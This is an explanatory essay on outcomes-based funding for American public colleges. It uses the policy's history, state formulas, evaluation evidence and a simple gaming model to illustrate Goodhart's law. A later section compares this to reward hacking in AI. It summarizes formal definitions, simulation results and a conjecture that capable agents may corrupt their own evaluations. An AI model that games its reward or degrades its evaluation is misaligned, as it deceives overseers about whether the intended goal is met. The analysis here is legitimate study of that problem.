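# What performance-based college funding shows about proxy optimization under institutional oversight

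## How American states pay colleges for results

Under performance-based funding, part of a public college's state money depends on measured results, such as the number of students who complete a degree. Many states and researchers now call it outcomes-based funding. Tennessee introduced it in 1979. *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021) counted 32 states that paid for results in the 2020 fiscal year. Those states budgeted $6.1 billion that way, about 9 percent of state general-fund money for public colleges.

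Economists would call the state the principal and the college its agent. The principal pays the agent to do a job, and the agent usually knows more about the job than the principal can find out. A legislature wants well-educated residents but cannot observe education directly, so it pays for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The overseer is the body that chooses the proxy, pays on it and can change it, which in higher education means a legislature or a state board. Developers of AI systems are in a comparable position when they train a model to score well on some measure of the behavior they want. That comparison does not come from the literature on colleges, so it needs its own argument. Still, college funding offers more than four decades of experience with an overseer that pays for a proxy.

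### What the older methods rewarded

States have traditionally funded public colleges through what *Formulating Success* (Mission, Dickason and colleagues, 2026) calls the "base-plus" model. Each college receives roughly what it received last year, and the legislature adds or cuts a little depending on the budget and politics. This gives colleges stability but doesn't reward them for improving. Many states later adopted formulas, often paying colleges a set amount per full-time-equivalent student (two half-time students count as one).

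Enrollment is a proxy too. A college funded by enrollment gains from recruiting and keeping students, whether or not they ever finish. A student who drops out after two years brings in as much money in those years as a classmate who goes on to graduate. Community colleges are two-year public colleges that traditionally admit anyone with a high school diploma. *Unintended Impacts of Performance Funding on Community Colleges and Universities* (Lahr, Pheatt and colleagues, 2014) cites a federal report that found that 14 percent of community college students earned a certificate or associate degree within three years.

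Legislators also had other reasons to pay for completion. They wanted more graduates in fields where employers were short of workers, and business groups pressed for this too. They also wanted to show taxpayers results for their money, and as Mission and colleagues point out, the budget is one of the few ways a legislature can strongly influence a college. The policy assumes that colleges could graduate more students but lack sufficient reason to do so. If a college instead lacks money or staff, that assumption is wrong, and withholding funds may make things worse.

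The change from paying for enrollment to paying for degrees may also be smaller than it looks, because a college paid by enrollment already loses money whenever a student drops out. Slaughter and Ortagus observe in *Four Lessons on Using Outcomes-Based Funding to Improve College Completion Rates* that both methods reward a college for keeping students enrolled and moving toward a credential.

### From a graduate to a payment

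In 2020 the most common metric in state funding formulas was the number of credentials awarded, which 28 of the 32 states used in some form. Twenty-one states paid for progress toward a degree, such as students returning for a second year, and 19 paid for transfers between two-year and four-year colleges. Only eight paid for outcomes after graduation, such as job placement or earnings.

The state can then count the students who achieve a result, which favors large colleges, or use a rate such as the percentage who graduate in four years, which does not. It can use one year's figure or an average of several. It then applies weights, so that a bachelor's degree is worth more than a short certificate, or an engineering degree more than a history degree. Many states also pay a premium for results in chosen fields or among chosen groups of students.

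The weighted count still has to become money, and states do this in different ways. Ohio uses rates. For its universities, the state takes three-year averages of courses completed and degrees awarded and multiplies them by amounts that it recalculates each year from what the universities actually spent. Kentucky divides up a pool. For each of five metrics, a university receives money in proportion to its share of the statewide total:

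payment = pool × (the college's results ÷ all colleges' results)

Sharing out a fixed pool gives colleges different incentives from paying a flat rate per result. Suppose three colleges with 500, 300 and 200 weighted results share a pool of $10 million. They receive $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. If the largest college raises its results by a tenth, to 550, its payment rises to about $5.24 million, and the other two lose about $240,000 between them even though their results haven't changed. If all three raise their results by a tenth, nobody's payment changes. Under a flat rate of $10,000 per result, the largest college's increase to 550 would earn it another $500,000, the other two would lose nothing, and the state would owe $10.5 million. A pool therefore protects the state's budget but makes the colleges compete with each other. Wallis (2026), in *Oklahoma rolled out a competitive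 funding formula for higher ed*, reported that Oklahoma's higher-education board introduced a competitive formula in 2026.

Colorado instead compares each university's performance on eight metrics with its own past performance, then scales the result by the university's previous share of state money. A university therefore competes mainly with itself, but its managers may find it hard to work out how much funding one more graduate would bring.

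Indiana's newest formula pays colleges a base amount for each credential that a state resident earns, with four levels running from short credentials to in-demand graduate degrees. It then adds a percentage of that amount for affordability, access and alignment with employers' needs. *Improving Outcomes-Based Performance Funding for Higher Education* (2026), from the Indiana Commission for Higher Education, sets these additions at 35, 25 and 40 percent for bachelor's degrees. The commission has not fixed the dollar amounts, but suppose the base for a bachelor's degree is $1,000. The university receives another $350 if the student finishes on time, $250 if the student received state financial aid, and $400 if the degree is in a field on the state's target list. A resident who meets all three conditions brings the university $2,000, assuming the state sums the additions rather than compounding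 them. The university receives only the $1,000 base for a resident who meets none of them, and nothing for a nonresident.

Meeting any one of the several criteria under a heading is enough to qualify. A university that has kept tuition within the commission's recommendation throughout the program earns the 35 percent on every resident's degree, including degrees finished late. The affordability payment therefore gives such a university no additional reason to help students graduate on time.

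### Bonus models, base models and the spread of the policy

Tennessee's 1979 program paid colleges a bonus on top of their regular funding for measures of student learning and institutional effectiveness. Ohio followed in 1995 and, according to Lahr and colleagues, Indiana in 2007. Researchers call this bonus model "performance funding 1.0". In the base model, or 2.0, the state ties regular funding to results, so a college with poor results can lose money it would otherwise have received. Ohio and Indiana moved to base models in 2009 and Tennessee in 2010. Tennessee kept its bonus program alongside the base model as a check on quality.

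Under a third arrangement, some states apply the formula only to any increase over the previous year's budget. Kansas did this from 2006, and in several years there was no increase to distribute.

The number of states paying colleges for results rose and fell before 2010, then grew quickly. Rosinger and colleagues spent nearly four years going through more than 2,000 budgets, laws and audits to establish which states had actually paid, and when. They found five states in 1997, nine in 2000, seven in 2005, ten in 2010, 25 in 2015 and 32 in 2020. In all, 41 states had such a policy at some point during that period, so a good many had tried it and stopped, including seven that paused or abandoned it between 2015 and 2020.

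Performance funding could be irregular, as it was in Missouri. The state paid for results from the 1990s until 2001. Its coordinating board approved a new system in 2002, but the legislature put no money into it. The state approved and funded another version from 2014 to 2016, and the governor withheld the money in 2017. The legislature had not used the model again by 2020, although state law still required it for 90 percent of any new funds. South Carolina's legislature required that all funding depend on results by 2000, but the share that did peaked at 7.6 percent in 2002, and the state then dropped the program.

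In about a fifth of the years when a state had an approved performance-funding policy for its four-year colleges, it paid nothing under that policy. The existence of a law is therefore poor evidence that colleges had money at stake.

The amounts have varied just as widely. The early bonus programs typically involved 1 or 2 percent of state funding. In 2014 Lahr and colleagues reported that performance determined 6 percent of base funding in Indiana and about four fifths in Ohio and Tennessee. Indiana's case shows that moving from bonuses to base funding did not by itself make the stakes high. By 2020 North Dakota distributed all of its college funding by results (in its case, completed credit hours), and Ohio did so for its two-year colleges. But half of the states that paid for results put less than 7 percent of their funds at stake, and three quarters around 20 percent or less.

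Even when a state bases a large share of college funding on results, a college can stand to lose only a little. Kentucky based 70 percent of its funding on results but guaranteed that no institution would lose any money in the first year of the new system. It capped losses at 1 percent in the second year and 2 percent in the third.

Percentages from different sources also measure different things. Mission and colleagues list Arkansas's formula for two-year colleges as 100 percent outcomes-based, while Rosinger and colleagues report that Arkansas put less than 2 percent of its general funds at stake in 2020. Some of that gap may reflect changes since 2020. But a formula based entirely on results can still determine only a small part of the funding, as in Michigan, where it applies only to annual increases.

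Rosinger and colleagues count 32 states that tied college funding to outcomes in the 2019–20 fiscal year. Slaughter and Ortagus give 34 of 57 for the same year, but they count "states or systems," so 32 is the better figure for the number of states. A count that includes systems can be higher because some states run more than one public system and fund each by its own rules. Minnesota, for instance, has had separate policies for the University of Minnesota and for its state colleges. Slaughter and Ortagus do not list their 57 states or systems, so the two counts cannot be matched exactly, but nothing in them conflicts.

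### Pennsylvania and Indiana in 2026

Pennsylvania created a performance-based funding model in November 2025 for Penn State, the University of Pittsburgh and Temple. The formula counts graduation rates, degrees in high-demand fields, affordability and enrollment of Pennsylvania residents, including low-income students with federal Pell Grants and transfers from community colleges. Governor Josh Shapiro proposed $30 million for the first year. The legislature approved $10 million, and Shapiro signed the budget on July 12, 2026 (Danahy, 2026, *Penn State's state budget support largely flat*).

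Penn State (2026) expected a little over $4 million of this, compared with $242.1 million in ordinary support, which was unchanged from the year before. Under 2 percent of its education appropriation was therefore at stake, about the same share as in the early bonus programs. The board of the state's regional universities had adopted performance-based funding in 2001 and later suspended it, so Penn State's announcement that Pennsylvania was adopting it for the first time is true only of these three universities.

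The universities lobbied for the policy. In June their leaders urged the legislature to fund the model (Bendapudi, Fry and Gabel, 2026, *Pa. higher ed leaders*). They had helped develop it, so they had a hand in choosing the measures that would be applied to their own universities. By September Penn State was asking for a $60 million pool for 2027–28. The universities had a financial reason to support the model, because the pool came on top of the regular appropriation. Slaughter and Ortagus also suggest that legislators may be more willing to raise college budgets when the money depends on results.

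Indiana lawmakers, facing a bleak revenue forecast, eliminated funding for the state's performance formula in the 2025 budget. The version in force from 2023 had 13 metrics, six to eight of which applied to each institution, and relied on data two years old. *Outcomes-Based Performance Funding* (Robison, 2026) reports that legislators, employers and college leaders complained that the formula was hard to understand and did not "move the needle". It accounted for 1 percent of state higher-education funding in 2024–25, according to *Indiana ties extra college funding to degrees completed and workforce outcomes* (Beck, 2026). The commission kept tracking the targets after the cut, and in October 2025 its officials reported that colleges had met only 21 percent of their goals for keeping graduates in the state (Indiana Capital Chronicle, 2025).

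In July 2026 the commission unanimously approved the simpler formula with the three additions. It would take effect in the 2027–28 fiscal year and run for two years if the State Budget Committee agrees and lawmakers fund it. Indiana moved to a base model in 2009, but the new payments would again be a bonus on top of base funding. According to *Higher education commission looks to revive college performance funding* (Klemann, 2026), the performance share has typically been 1 to 9 percent of the higher-education budget. Katie Jenner, the state's education secretary, expects that share to grow.

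Geoffrey Mearns, the president of Ball State University, told the commission in October that the plan was premature, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Ball State president questions timing of college performance funding push* (2026). He doubted there was time to win over lawmakers, who might not know that Ball State's appropriation was about the same as 20 years earlier, and he thought the colleges should keep their requests simple. The budget that zeroed out performance funding had also cut total higher-education funding by about 6 percent. Mearns objected on grounds of politics and priorities and did not dispute that degrees were the right thing to count.

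### Comparing states that paid with states that did not

Only some states adopted performance-based funding, and they started in different years, so researchers treat the record as a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control expose some places to a policy and not others, roughly as an experimenter would. By 2020, more than 50 peer-reviewed studies had examined the policy's effects. The national studies that try to isolate cause and effect mostly use a method called difference-in-differences.

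The method compares changes. Suppose that colleges in adopting states awarded an average of 1,000 degrees a year before the policy and 1,100 after it, while colleges in other states went from 900 to 980 over the same years. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the policy with 100 extra degrees. Comparing the two groups afterward would credit it with 120. Difference-in-differences takes the adopters' change and subtracts the change everywhere else:

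(1,100 − 1,000) − (980 − 900) = 20

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as the size of their colleges, and anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in college-going. The result estimates the policy's effect, provided that the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other states without the policy. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy began, but they cannot observe what would have happened in the adopting states without it.

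That assumption is somewhat doubtful here because states chose the policy and were not assigned it at random. A legislature worried about low graduation rates might adopt performance-based funding and pay for more tutoring in the same session, and the estimate would then include the tutoring's effect in the formula's. The timing was not random either. The number of states paying for results more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, after the Great Recession, and recessions change who goes to college and how much money colleges have. Advocacy groups also pushed the policy harder in some states than in others. Statisticians have since found further problems with the method when places adopt a policy at different times.

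Researchers also disagree about which states had the policy and when. Beck dates Indiana's policy to 2003, four years earlier than Lahr and colleagues do. Rosinger and colleagues compared four well-known datasets and found no state with the policy for which all four agreed on the years. Of the 12 national difference-in-differences studies they reviewed, four recorded only whether a state had the policy, so a state with 2 percent of its college funding at stake counted the same as one with 80 percent. The other eight recorded some features of the design, such as whether the money was a bonus or part of base funding, but none measured the share of funding at stake. If colleges respond only when money depends on their results, a study that counts unfunded years as years of the policy will underestimate the policy's effect when it is funded.

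## Proxies, gaming and the strength of an incentive

In economic theory, a college's response to performance-based funding depends heavily on how much money is at stake. A larger stake gives the college more reason both to improve its teaching and to look for ways of raising its figures without improving anything.

### An overseer who knows less than the party it pays

Principal-agent theory studies the problems that arise when an agent both knows more than the principal and wants something different. A university may care more about its research reputation than its graduation rate, and its staff know far more than state officials about how hard the courses are and which applicants are likely to struggle. If colleges wanted exactly what the legislature wanted, the legislature could give them the money and let them decide how to use it.

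A principal in this position can pay a fixed amount and accept whatever work the agent chooses to do, or it can pay on some measure of results. Older models treated this as a trade-off between effort and risk. Paying on results encourages effort, but results depend partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the best rate of pay for the simple case in which an agent's tasks don't interfere with one another:

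rate of pay = B ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

Here B is how much the principal values a little more effort, r is the agent's aversion to risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. If B, r and c are all 1, an error variance of 1 gives a rate of one half, and a variance of 3 gives one quarter. So the incentive should be weak when the measure is noisy, even if nobody manipulates it.

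Holmstrom and Milgrom focused mainly on agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. If the tests cover only basic skills, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on writing, curiosity and creative thinking. In most of their models the agent has one stock of attention to divide, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the others.

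They show that a fixed wage can then be best even when the measure is perfectly accurate. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, and the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Even a small bonus for punctuality rewards only speed, so the contractor puts all of that work into finishing quickly. Without the bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

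That result is extreme because any attention the contractor gives one task takes the same amount away from the other. When doing one task makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should reward the measured task more strongly. Tutoring may be like this, since it can help a student both learn and graduate.

A public university doesn't fit the theory's usual model of one principal and one agent. It answers to its governing board, its donors and the publishers of college rankings as well as to the legislature. The state pays the institution, but the grades come from professors who may never see any of the money. The incentive can therefore be much weaker by the time it reaches the classroom.

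### What counts as gaming

A college that tutors struggling students and so graduates more of them raises the proxy by serving the goal. Lowering pass marks may raise the proxy just as much, but it is gaming, which means raising the proxy in a way that doesn't serve the goal, whether or not that breaks a rule.

Some gaming is fraud, in which the reported number is false. *Incentivizing Higher Education Outcomes* (Weisbrod, 2025) describes two cases that involve college rankings rather than state funding. *U.S. News & World Report* ranked colleges partly by the share of their alumni who donated. The University of Oklahoma admitted overstating its share for 20 years; its latest figure was 14 percent instead of 9.7 percent. Albion College, in Michigan, asked graduating seniors for $30 each and recorded every gift as $6 a year for five years, so that one donation counted repeatedly. Weisbrod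 classes this as legal but misleading.

An auditor can catch a false number by comparing a college's reports with its records. The same comparison won't reveal that a college has made its courses easier, because the students it reported as passing really did pass.

Honest measurement errors, such as a registrar miscounting students who transferred, go in both directions and largely cancel out over many colleges and years, whereas gaming biases the figures upward. Weisbrod regards this bias as the main problem with performance measures, and blames much of it on the common practice of letting organizations report the results that determine their own rewards.

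Whether an action is gaming also depends on what the overseer wants. A university that raises its admission standards is gaming if the legislature wants more residents to earn degrees, but not if the legislature wants a more selective university. State formulas list metrics and weights, which don't always show which goal the legislature has.

Optimization pressure is how hard and how thoroughly the rewarded party searches for ways to raise the proxy. It increases with the money at stake and with the college's ability to search. A university with many data analysts can find opportunities that a small community college would miss, even when the same amount of money is at stake.

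### One college and 1,000 students

Suppose that a college enrolls 1,000 students. Of these, 600 are well prepared and graduate at a rate of 70 percent, and 400 are less prepared and graduate at 40 percent. That makes 420 + 160 = 580 graduates. The college can change its figures in several ways:

| What the college does | Entrants | Graduates | Graduation rate | Graduates expected from this intake |
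|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1,000 | 580 | 58% | 580 |
| Excludes 200 less-prepared students | 800 | 500 | 62.5% | 500 |
| Replaces those 200 with well-prepared students | 1,000 | 640 | 64% | 640 |
| Raises each group's rate by five points | 1,000 | 630 | 63% | 580 |

The last column applies the original rates, 70 and 40 percent, to whatever mix of students the college now enrolls.

If the state pays on the graduation rate, it rewards the college for excluding 200 students, 80 of whom would have graduated. Paying on the number of graduates protects the state against simple exclusion, because at $10,000 a graduate the college would lose $800,000 by excluding those students.

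Paying per graduate doesn't protect the state against a college that replaces less-prepared students with well-prepared ones, which raises both the graduation rate and the number of graduates. At $10,000 a graduate, replacing 200 students brings the college another $600,000, while raising both groups' graduation rates by five points brings in only $500,000. The state may gain nothing from the replacement. If the 200 well-prepared students come from a neighboring college, which enrolls the 200 less-prepared ones in exchange, and both colleges graduate each kind of student at the same rates as before, the neighbor loses the 60 graduates that the first college gains.

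Comparing the actual number of graduates with the number expected from the intake separates these cases. The two numbers are equal under exclusion and replacement, while the five-point rise produces 50 more graduates than expected.

But the five points could come from better teaching or from easier grading, and every figure in the table would be the same either way. To tell which, the state needs evidence that doesn't depend on the college's own grades, such as results from an outside examination.

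### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways a measure fails

Two social scientists, Donald Campbell and then Charles Goodhart, independently described the general problem in the 1970s, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, originally said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997.

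Campbell wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His law therefore covers damage to education as well as to the statistics about it.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four kinds. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, arises because a measure contains error, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. Suppose that half of the variance in colleges' one-year graduation rates reflects real differences and half is luck, with both following a bell curve. The best estimate for a college that scores 10 points above average is that it is really 5 points above. A state that gives a bonus to the top colleges therefore pays partly for luck, and many of the winners will score lower the following year.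 Averaging several years of data, as Ohio does, reduces the problem.

Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is often harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the expected value of the goal. They call this benign because the goal improves even as the score becomes a weaker guide to the differences among those selected. They also construct a case in which very large errors are much more common and tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for the highest scores in that case drives the goal toward its minimum.

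In extremal Goodhart, the proxy moves outside the range in which anyone has observed its connection with the goal. Among colleges that graduate 40 to 60 percent of their students, higher rates may well reflect better support. A state that extends this relationship to 95 percent could be misled, because an open-admissions college could probably reach that rate only by failing almost nobody, and the rate would then be a very poor measure of teaching.

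Causal Goodhart occurs when the overseer acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose that students who take 30 credits in their first year graduate more often, mainly because well-prepared students choose heavier loads. If the state then requires everyone to take 30 credits, it does nothing to prepare the other students, and the credit count no longer helps predict who will graduate. Manheim and Garrabrant also use the term for cases where the overseer manipulates the metric directly, as a state board would if it lowered the pass mark in a required course.

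Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Performance-based funding fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A college that is paid for each graduate and makes its courses easier has likewise raised the proxy in a way the state overlooked. Selective admission raises the proxy by choosing students rather than changing what happens to them, so it is closer to the variety that Manheim and Garrabrant call non-causal.

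Only adversarial Goodhart involves gaming by colleges. The other three kinds can occur when every college is honest and doing its best. So if a state finds that its colleges are awarding more degrees but its residents are no better educated, that doesn't show that the colleges gamed the formula.

### How the size of the stake changes the result

A small model shows why a larger stake can help at first and then do harm. It simplifies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, and its numbers are invented. A college puts effort e1 into real improvement and effort e2 into gaming:

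measure = a1e1 + a2e2

true value = b1e1 − b2e2

The a terms show how much a unit of each kind of effort adds to the measure. The b terms show how much good improvement does and how much harm gaming does. The state sees only the measure and pays s for each point.

Each kind of effort costs the college e²/(2k), so the first units are cheap and later ones cost more. A larger k means cheaper effort. The college increases each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That unit costs e/k and brings in s·a, which gives:

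e = s·a·k

Now suppose that every a and b is 1, k1 is 4 and k2 is 1, so that improvement is the easier way to raise the measure. Suppose also that e1 cannot exceed 4, because the college has a limited number of tutors and of students whom tutoring would help.

| Stake (s) | Improvement (e1) | Gaming (e2) | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
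| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |

Up to a stake of 1, the measure and the true value rise together. Beyond that, the college can't improve any further, so any further increase in the measure comes from gaming. At a stake of 5, the college reports its best results, but its true value is lower than it would be with no incentive.

The cap on improvement causes the reversal. Without the cap, the true value would be 3s, and a larger stake would always be better. So the case against high stakes depends on colleges running out of improvements they can make before they run out of ways to game. This may happen early if they are short of money or staff. But gaming has limits too, since a graduation rate cannot exceed 100%. If e2 could never exceed 3, the true value would never fall below 1, however high the stake.

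Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly consider an agent who can manipulate the measure, and conclude that the principal should weigh the waste from manipulation against the genuine work that the incentive brings. Weisbrod goes further and recommends weak incentives for higher education, combined with broader measures of performance. The model supports that advice only for a state already past the peak. Many states put only a small share of their funds at stake and may have been well short of the peak.

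Competition can add pressure even when the stake stays the same, as when colleges divide a fixed pool of money. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated people who compete on a proxy, with the intensity of competition set by the share in danger of losing their place. They tried hardest when competition was moderate. The system settled at a level of corruption that depended on how much information the proxy carried about the goal and how much people wanted to do the job well for its own sake. Braganza represents the proxy's information about the goal as the angle between the two. At 60 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy does half as much good as work aimed at the goal. At 90 degrees it does none, and beyond that it does harm. A state can therefore reduce gaming by choosing a better proxy or preserving its professors' sense of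 duty, as well as by lowering the stake.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

In reward hacking, the corresponding failure in AI, a system scores well on its reward but fails to serve the purpose the reward stood for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that current language models are vulnerable to it because developers train them on proxies such as human ratings and automatic checks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition and mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

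Their definition compares policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π can expect to earn and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

One policy scores higher on the proxy, while the other scores higher on the true reward. In the example of 1,000 students, suppose the state's goal is the number of graduates but it pays on the graduation rate. Excluding 200 students then gives the college a higher rate, while admitting everyone produces more graduates.

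A proxy that leaves something out isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it can't score higher by doing work the owner values less. An omission is safe when everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing included. This condition is hard to meet in education, where a degree count leaves out most of what students learn.

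Their main result is close to an impossibility theorem. If the agent may choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy alike. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are always some safe proxies that are neither identical to the goal nor useless. If this carries over to colleges, a state may do better by restricting what colleges can do, such as by fixing their admission rules, than by continuing to refine the measure.

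The definition is strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the agent never finds the policy that exploits it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and reserves the term reward hacking for an optimized policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. The two definitions give different results for the model college. Raising the stake from 1 to 3 increases the measure and reduces the true value, so the measure is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But a college at a stake of 3 still produces more true value than a college with no incentive. If the college with no incentive is the base policy, reward hacking in the sense of *Correlated Proxies* begins only when the stake passes 4.

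In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often extra optimization pressure does harm. They had programs pursue imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids to cross, and varied how closely the programs' behavior followed the proxy. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell as the pressure increased, which shows that a decline is common but not inevitable. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for colleges.

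*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI. It proves that if an agent has limited resources and is evaluated on only some aspects of quality, the agent will put less effort into the other aspects than it would under the best possible division of the same resources. The theorem doesn't imply that an incentive leaves the overseer worse off than no incentive would.

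Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent stops gaming within the evaluation and starts to degrade the evaluation itself. They name these two regimes after Goodhart and Campbell. Colleges can also influence their own evaluation. Pennsylvania's universities helped develop their formula, although helping to choose a measure is not in itself gaming.

### What an audit or an intake adjustment changes

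An audit can reduce either of two terms in the model. Striking some of the gamed results from the count reduces a2, the amount that gaming adds to the measure. Making gaming slower or riskier reduces k2, which is lower when gaming is harder. At a stake of 5, halving either term cuts gaming from 5 to 2.5 and raises the true value from −1 to 1.5.

The measure falls at the same time, from 9 to 5.25 if the auditors halve a2 and to 6.5 if they halve k2. An overseer who judged the audit by reported results would conclude that it had made the college worse. Either change also lets the state raise the stake more before the incentive does net harm, because the true value now reaches zero at a stake of 8 instead of 4. Neither change affects b2, the harm that each remaining unit of gaming does. An audit that takes up a lot of staff time may also lower the cap on improvement.

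An intake adjustment pays a college for graduates beyond the number its students' preparation would predict. It reduces a2 for selective admission, ideally to zero, but does not change a2 for easier grading. In the small model the two kinds of gaming have separate costs, so removing the reward for one has no effect on the other. If both use the same staff time, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's main models, some of the effort that went into choosing applicants may move to whatever still raises funding, including easier grading.

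The adjustment is also only as good as the state's information about students. Suppose the 400 less-prepared students are two groups of 200, one graduating at 50 percent and the other at 30 percent, and the college can tell them apart but the state cannot. If the college turns away the weaker group, it will have 420 + 100 = 520 graduates. The state still applies its average of 40 percent to the remaining 200, so it expects 500. The 20 extra graduates look like the result of better teaching, but they come from the college using what it knew about its applicants to decide whom to admit.

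## Whether the rewarded outcomes rose

Completion rates at public colleges improved markedly in the two decades before 2021, according to *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* (Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues, 2021). Complete College America's *Ending Unfunded Mandates* (2025) reports that graduation rates often rose after states adopted performance-based funding. The organization has promoted the policy for 13 years, yet it describes the gains as uneven and "in many cases, insignificant". States that kept their old formulas generally did about as well. Studies comparing the two groups have mostly found that paying for degrees produced few or no additional degrees.

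### The reviews and the size of the effect

*Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies published between 1998 and 2020, focusing mainly on those best able to isolate cause and effect. Inside Higher Ed reported that most had found modest effects or none.

*Performance Funding for Higher Education* (Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues, 2021) sorts the main results by type of credential. Eight studies found no effect on bachelor's degrees or graduation rates, and three found an increase of some kind. For associate degrees, three found no effect, one found a decrease, and one found different effects in different states. Certificates were the only credential for which every study found an increase somewhere.

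*A Systematic Review of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding in the US* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2024) covered 36 articles and concluded that the policy had not improved completion or equity. Most of the studies were inconclusive, regardless of how the policy was designed, and some of the statistically significant effects were positive while others were negative. Results were somewhat better at two-year colleges than at four-year ones.

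These reviews cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Counting studies also can't show whether a policy does nothing or has an effect too small for most studies to detect. The size of the estimates is more informative on that question.

Favero and Rutherford (2019), in *Will the Tide Lift All Boats?*, followed 520 public four-year institutions from 1993 to 2013. The institutions awarded an average of 22.8 degrees a year per 100 full-time-equivalent students. They awarded about 0.2 more under bonus models and about 0.4 more under base models. The base-model increase is less than 2 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.05 to 0.7 degrees.

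Neither model had a detectable effect on graduation or retention rates. For base models, the estimated change in the six-year graduation rate was −0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.6, so a large average gain is unlikely. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats each year in a state as separate evidence, although a state that does well one year tends to do well the next.

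A university can award more degrees without raising its graduation rate, because the rate covers only students who started college there full-time, while the degree count also includes part-time and transfer students.

### Ohio and Tennessee

Nearly all state funding for colleges in Ohio and Tennessee depended on performance, so if colleges elsewhere ignored the policy because too little money was at stake, colleges in these two states should have responded. Hillman, Fryar and Crespín-Trujillo studied both states from 2005 to 2015. Inside Higher Ed reported that they found no increase in bachelor's degrees in either state after the new formulas began. Associate degrees stayed roughly flat, and community colleges in both states awarded significantly fewer of them than community colleges in other states with performance-based funding. The only clear increase was in certificates at Tennessee's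 community colleges.

Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues classify the associate-degree result as a decrease, while the national analysis by Ortagus and colleagues classifies it as no effect, even though the two teams share some members. The difference may come from the comparison group, since a flat total can still be a decline relative to states where the number was growing.

Hillman and colleagues pointed out that both states were still phasing in the funding during these years. Both had also introduced policies on dual enrollment, in which high school students take college courses, and this could have affected the figures. The study period was also short for measuring bachelor's degrees. A student who entered a Tennessee university in 2010, when the base model began, and took five years to finish would have graduated in the study's last year.

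Ward and Ost (2021), in *The Effect of Large-scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education*, examined the same two states using difference-in-differences and synthetic control. Synthetic control compares a state, such as Ohio, with a mix of other states weighted to track it closely in the years before the policy. Any gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect. They found no evidence of improvement in key academic outcomes with either method.

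With only two states, a modest gain could be hard to tell from chance. Both states had also paid bonuses for results before, so the studies estimate the effect of tying much more money to results, which may differ from the effect of paying for results for the first time.

### Premiums and long-lasting policies

Some of the exceptions involve premiums. Amy Li, a higher-education researcher, found in 2020 that public four-year universities awarded modestly more degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) when their states paid extra for those degrees.

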